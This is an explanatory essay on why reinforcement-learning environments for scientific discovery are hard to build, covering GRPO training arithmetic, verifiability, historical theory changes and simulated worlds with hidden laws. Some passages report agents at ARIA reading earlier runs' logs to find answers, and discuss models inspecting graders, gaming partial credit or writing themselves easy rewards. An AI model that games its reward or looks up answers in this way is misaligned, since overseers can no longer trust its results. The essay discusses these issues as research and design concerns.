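# Reinforcement-learning environments for scientific discovery: why they are hard to build, and whether that lengthens AI timelines

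## What is a reinforcement-learning environment, and what would one for scientific discovery need?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. AI companies use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after first training them to predict text in a very large body of writing. They started with mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers. Scientific research is a less obvious fit because nobody knows the right answer beforehand, and testing an idea may take years of experiments. How soon AI might do research with little human help depends partly on how far developers can turn research into tasks for models to practise on.

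Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI after consulting 18 people in the field, define an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. A task adds a prompt that states an objective and a grader that scores whether the model met it. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout, and its score is the reward. People in the industry use these words loosely, so "environment" can mean a single coding problem with its files or a simulated website that supports hundreds of tasks.

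*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, a rule for what the model observes afterwards, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Partially observable" means that the model sees only some of the state and has to infer the rest. The unseen part is the contents of files the model has not opened in a coding task, and the law or mechanism under study in a discovery task.

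### One training step

Suppose a software library computes dates wrongly in leap years. The task gives the model a copy of the code, some failing unit tests (short programs that each check one behaviour) and an instruction to fix the bug. The environment is a sealed-off computer on which the model can read files, edit them and run commands. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a single-author book about training runs on one or a few processors, breaks the training step into six stages:

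1. The training software picks a batch of tasks, the leap-year bug among them.
2. The model makes several separate attempts at each task. Chance enters every choice of word, so the rollouts differ: one repairs the calendar function, another edits the wrong file. The software records the probability that the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) that it wrote.
3. The grader runs the tests on each finished attempt and returns 1 if all of them pass, 0 otherwise.
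4. The software compares each reward with the rewards of the other attempts at the same task. The result is the attempt's advantage.
5. For every token, the software computes how to change its probability: up if the attempt had a positive advantage, down if negative, with a cap on the size of the change.
6. The software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the changed model produces the next batch.

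Stage 2 takes most of the time, since the model has to write out every attempt in full before anything can grade it.

Stage 4 is where algorithms differ most. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the expectation from the group of rollouts itself. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

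$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Say the model tries the leap-year bug eight times and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. All eight attempts faced the same bug, so comparing them cancels out its difficulty. But every token in a passing attempt receives the same +1.73, even in useless detours.

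The cap in stage 5 can hold back unusual ideas because it limits how much an unlikely token's probability can rise. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that with the common setting of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2% in one update, while a token at 90% could rise to 100% without reaching the cap. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28% to counter what it calls entropy collapse, a quick loss of variety during training that leaves the rollouts in some groups nearly identical.

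### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean (0 if they fail, 1 if they pass), so every advantage is 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Verma describes a run on a task too hard for the model, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps.

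If each rollout on a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, a group of *n* rollouts has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of containing at least one success. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and at that group size the chance of at least one success drops quickly as tasks get harder.

| Success rate per rollout | At least one success in 64 | At least one success in 128 | Rollouts needed for an even chance |
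|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | 92% | 35 |
| 1% | 47% | 72% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 12% | 693 |

Several of the people Barber and Denain consulted had arrived at a similar threshold from practice. They wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Making 693 attempts at a coding task is a matter of paying for the compute, but it would be infeasible if each attempt included a week of laboratory work.

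A single success among 64 attempts also has a large effect on the update, because its advantage is about +7.9, compared with −0.13 for each of the others. This is useful if the success is real, but if the grader made a mistake, the update reinforces the wrongly rewarded behaviour just as strongly.

There are ways to keep training when many tasks give no learning signal. *DAPO* discards tasks on which all rollouts get the same score and keeps sampling until the batch is full of tasks on which scores differ. Verma's search agent at first wrote malformed queries and scored zero every time, but a short round of imitation training on a few hundred good examples made some attempts pass, so RL could start. Partial credit also helps, for instance a reward equal to the share of tests passed, though Verma warns that a graded score opens more ways to gain points without getting the answer right. A model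 can also learn when most training steps show no reward. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because 70% of its steps showed none, but it was learning steadily from the rest. All of these remedies need some success, however, and for a hard open problem in science the success rate may be far below anything in the table.

### What a discovery environment has to contain

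In the leap-year bug, the question is already settled. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) says that an ordinary task supplies a problem, a way of representing it, an objective, a set of tools and an evaluator, and that discovery can require changing any of these. For example, two explanations may fit every observation because the available measurement cannot distinguish them. Somebody then has to think of another measurement, since another answer would not help. So the environment needs an open question, preferably one that the model can reformulate.

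Trainers, however, have reason to want problems that the available experiments can settle. In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup (2026) built 27 families of generated puzzles and simulations, each with a hidden truth such as a fault in a resistor network or a confounder in a causal graph. The model runs experiments under a budget and commits to an answer, which a program checks. Lorup shows the model the complete scoring rule and rejects any instance whose answer the permitted experiments cannot settle. Rejecting those instances makes the reward trustworthy, but it also removes the situation that Yang and colleagues regard as the mark of discovery. It is hard to see how one environment could fully provide both that situation and a trustworthy reward.

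The model's actions must also produce evidence that it did not have before. Yang and colleagues argue that a codebase, a simulator, a robotic platform or a physical laboratory can provide this evidence, as long as the model does not control what it observes. But an environment can offer experiments without teaching a model to choose them. Lorup checked for this by running every permitted experiment in a fixed order and giving the readings to an ideal reasoner. This solved 98–100% of instances in tasks that required telling mechanisms apart, so the difficulty in those tasks was in the analysis. It solved only 2–28% in rule-induction tasks, where the experiments had to be well chosen.

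An environment also needs a way to score the agent's work. Lorup's score is all or nothing and comes at the end. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) instead uses a hidden graph of the evidence that an analysis should produce, and rewards each step that yields a piece of it. Ten domain experts reviewed the grading rules for scientific plausibility, but they did not measure how often the grader judged actual rollouts correctly. Such a graph exists only where somebody already knows what a good analysis would find.

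The arithmetic in the previous section implies that an environment needs tasks of varying difficulty. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that the model begins to solve the 0% tasks as training proceeds, and retiring a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. Lorup generates tasks at graded levels of difficulty and admits a level only after testing it on 64 instances. The ideal reasoner must solve at least 75% of them, the best strategy that skips the reasoning no more than 25%, and any known shortcut no more than 35%. Designers can change the difficulty of a generated puzzle by adjusting its settings, but nobody can measure the pass rate for a real open problem beforehand or lower it to a target such as 5%.

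Finally, the model must not be able to look the answer up. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe running AI agents at ARIA, a British research-funding agency, in virtual worlds with invented laws of nature. Some agents read the logs of earlier runs when they could reach them, so the researchers isolated each run. They also keep the invented laws unpublished so that future models are not trained on them. Lorup similarly uses secret keys for the test instances and leaves out famous puzzles such as the twelve-coin problem. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) adds that the model must be unable to inspect the grader. These precautions are easier to take with an invented world than with a published finding, which a model may have absorbed in its original training even if it has no web access. But reading others' findings is part of real research, so an environment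 that forbids it leaves out a skill that scientists need.

### Rediscovering, optimising, explaining

Claims that an AI system has "made a discovery" cover three achievements that place very different demands on a grader.

AI systems can rediscover some known results. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) split each of three papers selected for talks at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, into about ten findings. They then gave groups of AI agents each paper's research question, without the findings or access to the web. Their system, Station, recovered 62.7% of the findings on average; two rival systems recovered between 14% and 21%. Station's models may have remembered some findings from training, but memory alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the rivals ran on the same or similar models and did much worse. The agents' work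 could be graded because the findings were already known. A model trained with a reward for matching known findings would get no reward for a true finding that the original researchers had missed.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, optimises a known metric. It keeps a population of programs, has a language model alter the better ones, and retains whatever scores well. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes, the user typically provides the scoring program, or evaluator. The results can be new, since recognising a better answer doesn't require knowing the best one. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that the approach reaches only domains that have evaluators. Writing the evaluator can be a large part of the science. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a search for an exact formula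 for the gravitational radiation of cosmic strings, in which the score was the gap between each proposed formula and a precise numerical solution. The search found six new derivations after a person had recognised that this gap was what to measure.

A system can also find a new explanation. Explanations are hard to score, as Du and Chung show with an example from neural network research. A list of every weight and computation in a circuit describes it perfectly, yet researchers value it far less than an account of how the circuit does its job. *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025) similarly objects to treating discovery purely as optimising answers to well-defined questions, because that leaves out where new questions come from. Current agents seem weakest here. In a talk reported in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind described agents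 that improve a metric step by step but do not reliably make conceptual leaps. Du and Chung saw something similar in one task, where Station's agents located the internal signals that the original paper had found but missed its deeper point, that the network plans both forwards and backwards.

The blogger shash42 is more hopeful in *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*. Shash42 argues that a result may take years to reach, but once someone understands it, others can verify and reproduce it with much less effort, and RL exploits this kind of gap. The argument is good for effects, which a second laboratory can reproduce. It is weaker for explanations, because reproducing a finding doesn't establish whether the insight was worth having.

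### What timelines take for granted

AI timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach given levels of capability, depend on this kind of training to different degrees. A forecast that extends the recent pace in coding to all of research assumes either that developers can build graders for research or that skill learned on gradable tasks transfers to the rest. A forecast of AI that writes code and runs analyses while people choose the questions requires neither assumption. These assumptions matter most for research taste, which *You can't skip exploration* describes as a learned feel for the value of information, because a good choice of experiment earns reward only if the grader can detect what it led to. One forecast quoted in Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* makes the same distinction, predicting end-to-end coding in one or two years but leaving some doubt, even over long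 timescales, about work that is hard to verify, such as the discovery of CRISPR.

"Research" in such forecasts can mean research on AI itself or science at large, and an obstacle to one may not impede the other. An experiment in AI research is usually a program that can be run in many copies at once, and some of the field's goals, such as training a small model faster, can be measured numerically. Experiments in biology or chemistry use up materials and take time, for example while cells grow, and Rowstron and Chadha stress that their virtual worlds are no substitute for a wet laboratory. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI across the sciences, finds some of the clearest gains in mathematics and computer science. AI research could therefore become largely automated while laboratory science is still limited by its instruments.

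But some AI research is hard to verify, and some laboratory work has a clear measure of success. All five of Du and Chung's tasks concern neural networks and run entirely on computers, yet none has a metric for whether an agent is getting closer to a solution. An alloy's hardness is a good metric, but obtaining it takes a furnace. Slow experiments would hold back AI in metallurgy far more than in AI research, while the lack of a trustworthy score can hold it back in both.

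## Why is a discovery harder to reward than a correct answer?

Some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku puzzle takes a long time to fill in, but anyone can check a finished grid in moments. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that this gap largely determines what RL can teach. His "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

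1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a grader can check many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

The law is a rule of thumb, and Wei does not measure the proportion. His evidence is that AI has solved most of the field's benchmarks, nearly all of which have the first four properties. But he also notes that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks on which the law could have failed. They are better evidence that AI will solve what is easy to check than they are of how badly training goes when one of the properties is missing.

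The table applies Wei's list to four kinds of result.

| | Unit test | Formal proof | Drug candidate | New physical theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, if the tests cover what users need | Yes, for the statement as written | Partly: potency and safety can conflict | Experts may disagree for decades |
| Speed | Seconds | Seconds | Fast for a predicted score, years for an effect in patients | Years to centuries |
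| Scale | Yes | Yes | Only for predicted scores | No |
| Low noise | Mostly, though tests miss bugs | Yes | Predictions match experiments poorly | A better theory can fit existing data worse |
| Continuous reward | Share of tests passed | No, except by averaging over attempts | Yes | No agreed scale |

Proofs written in a formal language are easy to reward because programs called proof assistants can check every step. Within seconds, the program either accepts the proof or returns a detailed error message, as Bisht, Kumar and colleagues note in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). They argue that AI is not ready for autonomous work in the natural sciences, but they do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics.

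Checks like these are easy to run partly because someone did the work beforehand. Wei points out that a competition problem becomes trivial to grade once the trainer has the answer key, and a coding problem becomes easy to grade once someone has written thorough tests. A trainer can't prepare an answer key for an unknown result without first making the discovery.

A drug candidate can be scored cheaply with software or tested in a laboratory, which is more expensive. Software can predict the activity of far more molecules than a laboratory could make, but Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, warn that such predictions correlate poorly with experimental success. They used their system SAGA to design antibiotics against the bacterium *E. coli*, then made and tested its 28 best candidates. A model trained on the predicted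 score would have received a high reward for all 28, but only four stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth when combined with a second compound that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to cross. Only one of the four did little harm to human cells at the dose it needed, and it still needs to become more potent.

### Theories that looked worse when they were new

New physical theories do worst in the table. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed them in a 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, after interviewing Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, about how scientists recognise progress. Patel disputes the idea that AI will be unusually good at scientific breakthroughs because experiments make science verifiable. He argues that checking a major theory can take decades or centuries, that experiments seldom rule out every alternative, and that the theory we now consider better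 may at first have made worse predictions. If he is right, it is hard to use RL to train a model to make big conceptual breakthroughs.

His longest example is heliocentrism. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it does, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year (stellar parallax). Nobody could see any shift, and his contemporaries dismissed the idea. When Copernicus revived it in 1543, his model was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, which astronomers had been correcting for well over a thousand years. Nor was it simpler. Ptolemy had let planets move uniformly around an off-centre point, and because Copernicus refused to do this, he had to add more epicycles (small circles riding on larger ones).

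Copernicus's model had two advantages over Ptolemy's. It explained without special additions why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, and it implied that Venus should have phases like the Moon's, which Galileo observed in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's model, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, had both advantages too. Friedrich Bessel first measured stellar parallax, which is evidence that the Earth moves, in 1838. A grader that scored theories on accuracy in 1543 would have rewarded Ptolemy, and one that also tested them on the phases of Venus in 1610 could not have distinguished Copernicus's model from Brahe's.

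The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* confirms that astronomers looked for parallax without success for nearly three centuries after Copernicus. It adds that by 1838 they had long regarded heliocentrism as an established fact. The 2,000 years between Aristarchus and Bessel were therefore the wait for the parallax test, and astronomers accepted heliocentrism well before that wait ended. Patel accepts this and attributes their earlier decision to a mixture of judgement and heuristics that nobody understands well enough to write down, let alone turn into a reward.

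The second example concerns Uranus and Mercury, which both strayed from the orbits that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain Uranus's path, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's elliptical orbit was rotating by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allowed, so astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that astronomers knew about Mercury's discrepancy for decades without giving up on Newton's theory, and that the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought they were right to persist.

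An outcome-based grader would give the same reasoning full marks for Neptune and zero for Vulcan. That alone would not ruin a training run, because RL averages over many tasks. But across those tasks, a model rewarded for explaining anomalies correctly would learn to blame the equipment or an overlooked object, because that would nearly always be right. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Nielsen says, loosely, that 99.9% of apparent exceptions to a theory have some mundane cause. For example, two Pioneer spacecraft drifted off course because they radiated slightly more heat in one direction than the other. At Nielsen's rate, a batch of 64 anomalies would have about a 6% chance of including at least one that called for a new theory.

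Prout's hypothesis is the most awkward of Patel's cases to grade. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Most measurements fitted, but chlorine came out at 35.5. His followers blamed impurities, yet no chemical process could remove them. Some then suggested allowing simple fractions, but better measurements gave 35.46, which didn't fit that version either. Almost a century passed before scientists understood that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights, which the chemical methods of the time could not separate. About three-quarters of chlorine atoms weigh close to 35 and the rest close to 37, which averages to about 35.5. A grader that scored the hypothesis by its fit to the measurements would therefore have given a largely correct idea a lower score as the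 measurements improved.

Lakatos discusses this case in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. The measurement refuted Prout only if the sample was a pure element, and Lakatos points out that chemists called it pure because they assumed their purification methods worked. Prout's theory conflicted with a theory about purification, and the theory about purification was wrong. A grader that treated 35.5 as the known answer would have built the chemists' mistake into the reward. This problem is separate from delay, since the grader could have given the wrong reward in seconds.

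### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Patel explains these cases using Lakatos, who held that the unit to judge is a research programme, a series of theories that share a core of central claims. For Newtonians the core was the laws of motion and gravity. Scientists surround the core with a "protective belt" of other assumptions, such as the number of planets, and when a prediction fails they change the belt and keep the core.

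Lakatos had a test for when this is legitimate. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts unexpected facts and at least some of those predictions come true. One of his standard examples is Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. A programme is degenerating if it predicts nothing new or its new predictions keep failing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a degenerating programme can recover, so the verdict is always provisional, and a trainer using the test as a reward could not set a date for the final score.

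However, part of the test can be applied early. Lakatos says that one can verify immediately whether a revised theory makes new predictions, which he calls "theoretical progress". "Empirical progress", the success of those predictions, takes longer to verify, but he requires it only now and then. A trainer could therefore reward a model straight away for revising a theory in a way that exposes it to new tests. Patel's argument omits this option.

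This reward would be easy to hack, though. By Lakatos's definition, adding a completely unrelated claim to a theory can count as progress, a problem he discusses and philosophers call the tacking paradox. A model could add a prediction about next year's wheat harvest to Newton's laws and be rewarded for it. Lakatos's remedy is to require a closer connection between the addition and the original theory than the word "and" provides, which he describes as a sort of simplicity requirement. Scientists can usually recognise such a connection, but a trainer would need a program or a model that recognised it just as reliably, even when RL optimises against it.

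Patel also concludes from this history that if nobody can tell in advance which programme will succeed, a community of AI scientists should keep many alive at once. Individual models should defend unpopular ideas for a long time, as Prout's followers did. Current models may be too alike for this. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four developers the text of 102 papers in biology and materials science and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each one. They then estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contained. When the ten came from ten different models instead of one, the number rose only from 2.9 to 3.6 for the materials papers and from 2.6 to 3.1 for the biology papers. Some of this overlap may exist because every model had read the same paper. Even so, running several companies' models together would be a poor substitute for a field of researchers who persistently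 disagree.

### How much of research the argument covers

Unlike the work of Copernicus and Einstein, most research tests particular claims within a theory that everyone involved accepts, and a trainer can often score that kind of research. Each task in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, for instance, consists of a hypothesis, a dataset and a verifier. Even Newton did a good deal of work that a competent mathematician could have checked at once. Lakatos describes how Newton began with a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed Sun, then let both bodies move because his own third law required it, and later treated them as balls instead of points. Neither change depended on a new observation. A reader commenting on Patel's essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast site also objects that some of the most valuable science is in biology, where experiments can be fairly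 quick.

This reply excludes most research from Patel's argument, but ordinary laboratory work can still have Prout's problem on a smaller scale. Bisht and colleagues give the example of the search for solid battery electrolytes. A researcher who wants to know how well a material conducts ions measures its electrical response, then has to work out how much of the result comes from the material itself, from the boundaries between its grains, or from poor contact with the electrodes. As with the weight of chlorine, someone has to interpret the reading before it can be treated as a fact about the material, and a grader that interprets it wrongly will give the wrong reward.

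A trainer can also hold back some data and reward theories that predict it. This works well where the data exist. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 180,000 structures that experimenters had determined over several decades. Nielsen puts the cost of that work at several billion dollars. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he calls AlphaFold mainly a story about acquiring data. Patel doubts that the method would have found heliocentrism. He says a model trained in 1500 to predict the positions of planets would just keep adding epicycles, because moving the Sun to the centre would not at first have improved its predictions.

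Nielsen answers that one could force such a model to simplify its account repeatedly. He also points out that Einstein had a reason to replace Newton's theory of gravity without any new experiment. Special relativity forbids any influence from travelling faster than light, and Newton's gravity acts instantly. A grader could reward a model for noticing a contradiction like that, but resolving it is much harder and took Einstein years and several failed attempts.

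It may also be unnecessary to reward every stage. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggests that a powerful enough agent could go from the observations to something like Newton's theory without passing through Copernicus's. Heliocentrism with Kepler's laws predicted better than Ptolemy's theory, so a grader with no foresight could have rewarded an agent that got that far. But a longer leap succeeds less often. If no rollouts reach the better theory, they all score worse than Ptolemy's, and RL will train the model to stay with epicycles.

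The third reply is that human scientists evidently learned to choose between theories without waiting for the reward of later confirmation. Astronomers accepted Copernicus's view long before Bessel measured parallax, almost three centuries after Copernicus died. Physicists likewise accepted Einstein's view of time well before about 1940, when measurements of muons (short-lived particles created by cosmic rays) showed that they decay more slowly when moving fast, as relativity predicts. Something available at the time must have guided these choices, and perhaps a trainer could reward that instead. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel wonders whether one could give AI the taste for simplicity and elegance that served Newton and Einstein.

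Nielsen argues that a taste learned from past successes is least reliable where it matters most, because fields get stuck where the methods that worked before have stopped working. Experts also disagreed with one another. By his account, the outstanding physicists Lorentz, Poincaré and Michelson never fully accepted special relativity, so a model trained to imitate the best physicists of 1905 would have learned from contradictory judgements. The historical record also has survivorship bias, because we remember the stubborn scientists who turned out to be right far better than those who kept looking for Vulcan, the nonexistent planet once proposed to explain Mercury's orbit.

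So Patel's argument holds for a small but important part of science. When a major new theory appears, no known grader can reliably distinguish it from a rival that will fail, so RL can't reward the breakthrough directly. A model might still learn to make such breakthroughs by training on tasks that are easier to check. The argument affects timelines only if the forecast depends on breakthroughs of this kind.

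### When the objective itself changes

Another commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objects that "RL needs a fixed objective; science is the discipline of editing the objective." Faster experiments would not resolve this objection.

Even in mathematics, a proof assistant can check a theorem about polyhedra only after someone has defined "polyhedron". Euler conjectured that for any polyhedron, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Lakatos's discussion of a counterexample, a solid cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside, for which the sum is four. Mathematicians could give up the conjecture or restrict it to a narrower class of solids, and much of the progress came from working out which class.

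Bisht and colleagues argue that in the natural sciences, the right reward changes in response to what an investigation finds. Suppose a system's reward depends on how closely a simulation agrees with an experiment. If a material performs much worse in the laboratory than the simulation predicted, the system may discard the material, whereas a good researcher might conclude that the simulation is missing something and try to fix it. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* finds that most current methods implicitly assume fixed objectives, although the goals of real research change as evidence comes in.

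Roberta Raileanu holds a milder version of this view. In the abstract of *Superhuman Scientific Discovery*, her talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, she says that current systems struggle to devise their own research problems. But she lists RL as part of the solution, along with open-ended search and meta-learning, here meaning getting better at discovery itself. The blunter claim that in science "the objective is not given" is Air Street Press's wording in its report of another talk she gave that year. That talk included a good example of the problem. Someone trying to build a computer in the 1800s needed the vacuum tube, not a better abacus. Engineers later invented the vacuum tube to amplify radio signals, and rewarding better calculating machines would not have encouraged work on radio.

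Raileanu suggests also rewarding ideas for being novel or interesting, with a language model as the judge for now. For meta-learning, her team built a generator of machine-learning research tasks, described in *DiscoGen* (2026). The paper reports that tuning a research agent's instructions on more tasks made them work better, even on tasks unlike those used for tuning. This is encouraging for training agents to solve research problems, but the problems are already posed, so the agent gets little practice at choosing what to work on.

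Several groups have built systems that rewrite their own objectives. In SAGA, language-model agents propose scoring functions, an optimiser searches for molecules that score well, and the agents study the results and revise the scores. When designing antibiotics, SAGA's fully automatic mode detected that its most active molecules were unlike usable drugs and contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. It wrote a score for metabolic stability and added it to the objective. A version that could not revise its objectives kept raising predicted activity and produced less drug-like molecules. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) describes an agent that writes new proxy rewards for a combinatorial optimisation problem.

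These systems show that software can get better results by revising a proxy reward, but people still set the goal that the proxies serve. SAGA's users told it to find potent, non-toxic molecules that did not resemble existing antibiotics, and nothing in its design would have led it to pursue a vaccine instead. *Habitats* (2026) goes further by evolving a population of reward functions, each paired with an agent trained on it. A pair survives only if its agent does better on its own reward than every other agent and beats random behaviour. That rule never changes, and it selects for rewards that an agent can learn to specialise in, whether or not they have any scientific value.

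Some fixed rule of this sort is hard to avoid. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) suggests that the ability to invent new objectives may be an important characteristic of human-like intelligence. But a model that can write its own reward during training can write an easy one, so something outside its control has to determine whether the new objective was an improvement.

The commenter's claim is therefore too strong. RL needs a stable final verdict, but a model can change its aims many times within a rollout before that verdict. If the battery researcher was right to fix the simulation, its later predictions will be more accurate, and a trainer can reward that. The objection holds where scientists disagree about the final standard. In 1543 one astronomer could reasonably prefer Ptolemy for his accuracy and another Copernicus for his more natural account of why planets appear to move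 backwards, and they could not have settled by measurement which mattered more. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI's future in science, predicts that such choices will stay partly with people, and that a new community of "reward function engineers" will design the rewards and amend them as the research proceeds.

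## Can simulated worlds with a hidden answer teach discovery?

In a simulated world, a theory can be checked against the correct answer, because the trainer's own program sets the world's laws. Nobody could check Copernicus's theory this way when he published it. The program hides a law or mechanism, the agent runs experiments within a budget, and a second program, the verifier, compares the agent's answer with the hidden law or mechanism.

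A simple example is the easiest group-testing task in Openhagen Worlds, Lorup's suite of generated puzzles and simulations. One of 32 samples is contaminated, and the agent has five tests to find it. Each test can pool any set of samples and is positive if the contaminated one is among them. Five tests are just enough if the agent halves the candidates each time, from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. An agent that tested samples one by one and then guessed would be right only 19% of the time. The verifier only has to compare the agent's answer with the correct label, but the agent can't answer reliably without planning its tests well.

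### Keeping the answer out of the model's memory

Language models have read physics textbooks, so a simulator that ran on ordinary physics would partly test recall. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by altering known laws. According to an unsigned summary of the paper, the changes include turning a plus sign into a multiplication or a square into a cube. The altered laws still have consistent units (*Model Discovery Agent*, 2026), so they look like physics but appear in no textbook. The benchmark has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. In some tasks the agent can probe the altered law directly, and in others the law is part of a larger system with other equations.

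The larger systems are much harder. According to Lorup, reasoning models recovered 70–100% of the laws in the easiest setting, but only two of them exceeded 6% in the hardest. GPT-5 did best there, at 40%, according to the summary. It came out in August 2025, so current models may well do better. Zheng and colleagues also found that giving the more capable models a code interpreter could make them worse, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for a law that fitted only roughly.

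*PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) keeps the real physics and removes clues about it instead. It turns 97 physics problems into simulations in which an agent sets some variables and observes another. Each problem comes at four levels of prior knowledge. At the first level, the agent reads a full description. The next levels remove the description, then the meanings of the variables, and finally their names. A model can recall the formula for a pendulum when the variables are called "length" and "gravity", but has to experiment when it sees only "var_1" and "var_2". Comparing results across the levels shows how much of a model's success depends on what it already knew.

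Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, object that these benchmarks give away the structure of the problem, when real breakthroughs often depend on working out which variables matter. They built 22 worlds with stranger physics, including invisible particles, extra dimensions and a force that periodically reverses. The agent places test particles, watches how they move, then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts their motion. To pass, the agent needs a prediction error below 10% on new particles and a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 for its explanation, which a language model grades using an expert's marking guide. DiscoveryWorld, a text-based simulator from 2024 with 120 tasks, had already distinguished between completing a task and explaining the result.

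Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 predicted the particles' motion more accurately but passed only 36% of the worlds in five attempts. Its predictions kept improving as it ran more experiments, but its explanations stopped improving after four rounds. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to choose a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. Rewarding only predictive accuracy in training would reinforce that habit.

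They also tested the models with randomly chosen experiments. Both of these models did better when they chose their own, but it made little difference for the open models. This comparison is useful to a trainer because a model that does equally well with random experiments hasn't learned to choose useful ones.

Changing the laws protects against recall only while the changed laws stay secret. Wiemann and colleagues therefore keep half of their worlds private, much as Rowstron and Chadha do with theirs at ARIA. With Lorup's secret keys, a company can train on the same kinds of puzzle without seeing the test.

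### When no experiment can settle the answer

A hidden answer makes a fair reward only if the permitted experiments can reveal it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if perfect data would determine its value. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, give the example of a drug taken by mouth. A standard model gives its concentration in the blood at time *t* as

$$C(t)=\frac{F}{V}\cdot\frac{aD}{a-b}\left(e^{-bt}-e^{-at}\right)$$

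where *D* is the dose, *F* the fraction that reaches the blood, *V* the volume the drug spreads through, and *a* and *b* the rates at which the body absorbs and removes it. *F* and *V* appear only as the ratio *F*/*V*, so doubling both leaves every reading unchanged. Taking four times as many blood samples doesn't help, and neither does sampling for three days instead of one. Injecting the drug into a vein does help, because then *F* is 1 by definition.

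A program can find such problems by calculating how much each reading would change if each unknown changed slightly. It arranges the results in a table called a sensitivity matrix, with one column per unknown. If the columns are not independent, some combination of the unknowns can usually change without affecting any reading. The drug model has four unknowns but only three independent columns, and adding the injection gives it a fourth.

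Shetty and Braga-Neto audited the 11 public worlds of DiscoverPhysics with related methods and found that two of them ask for something no permitted experiment can determine. The designers of those worlds defined the force through an operator called the fractional Laplacian, with a setting α. The resulting force is exactly proportional to

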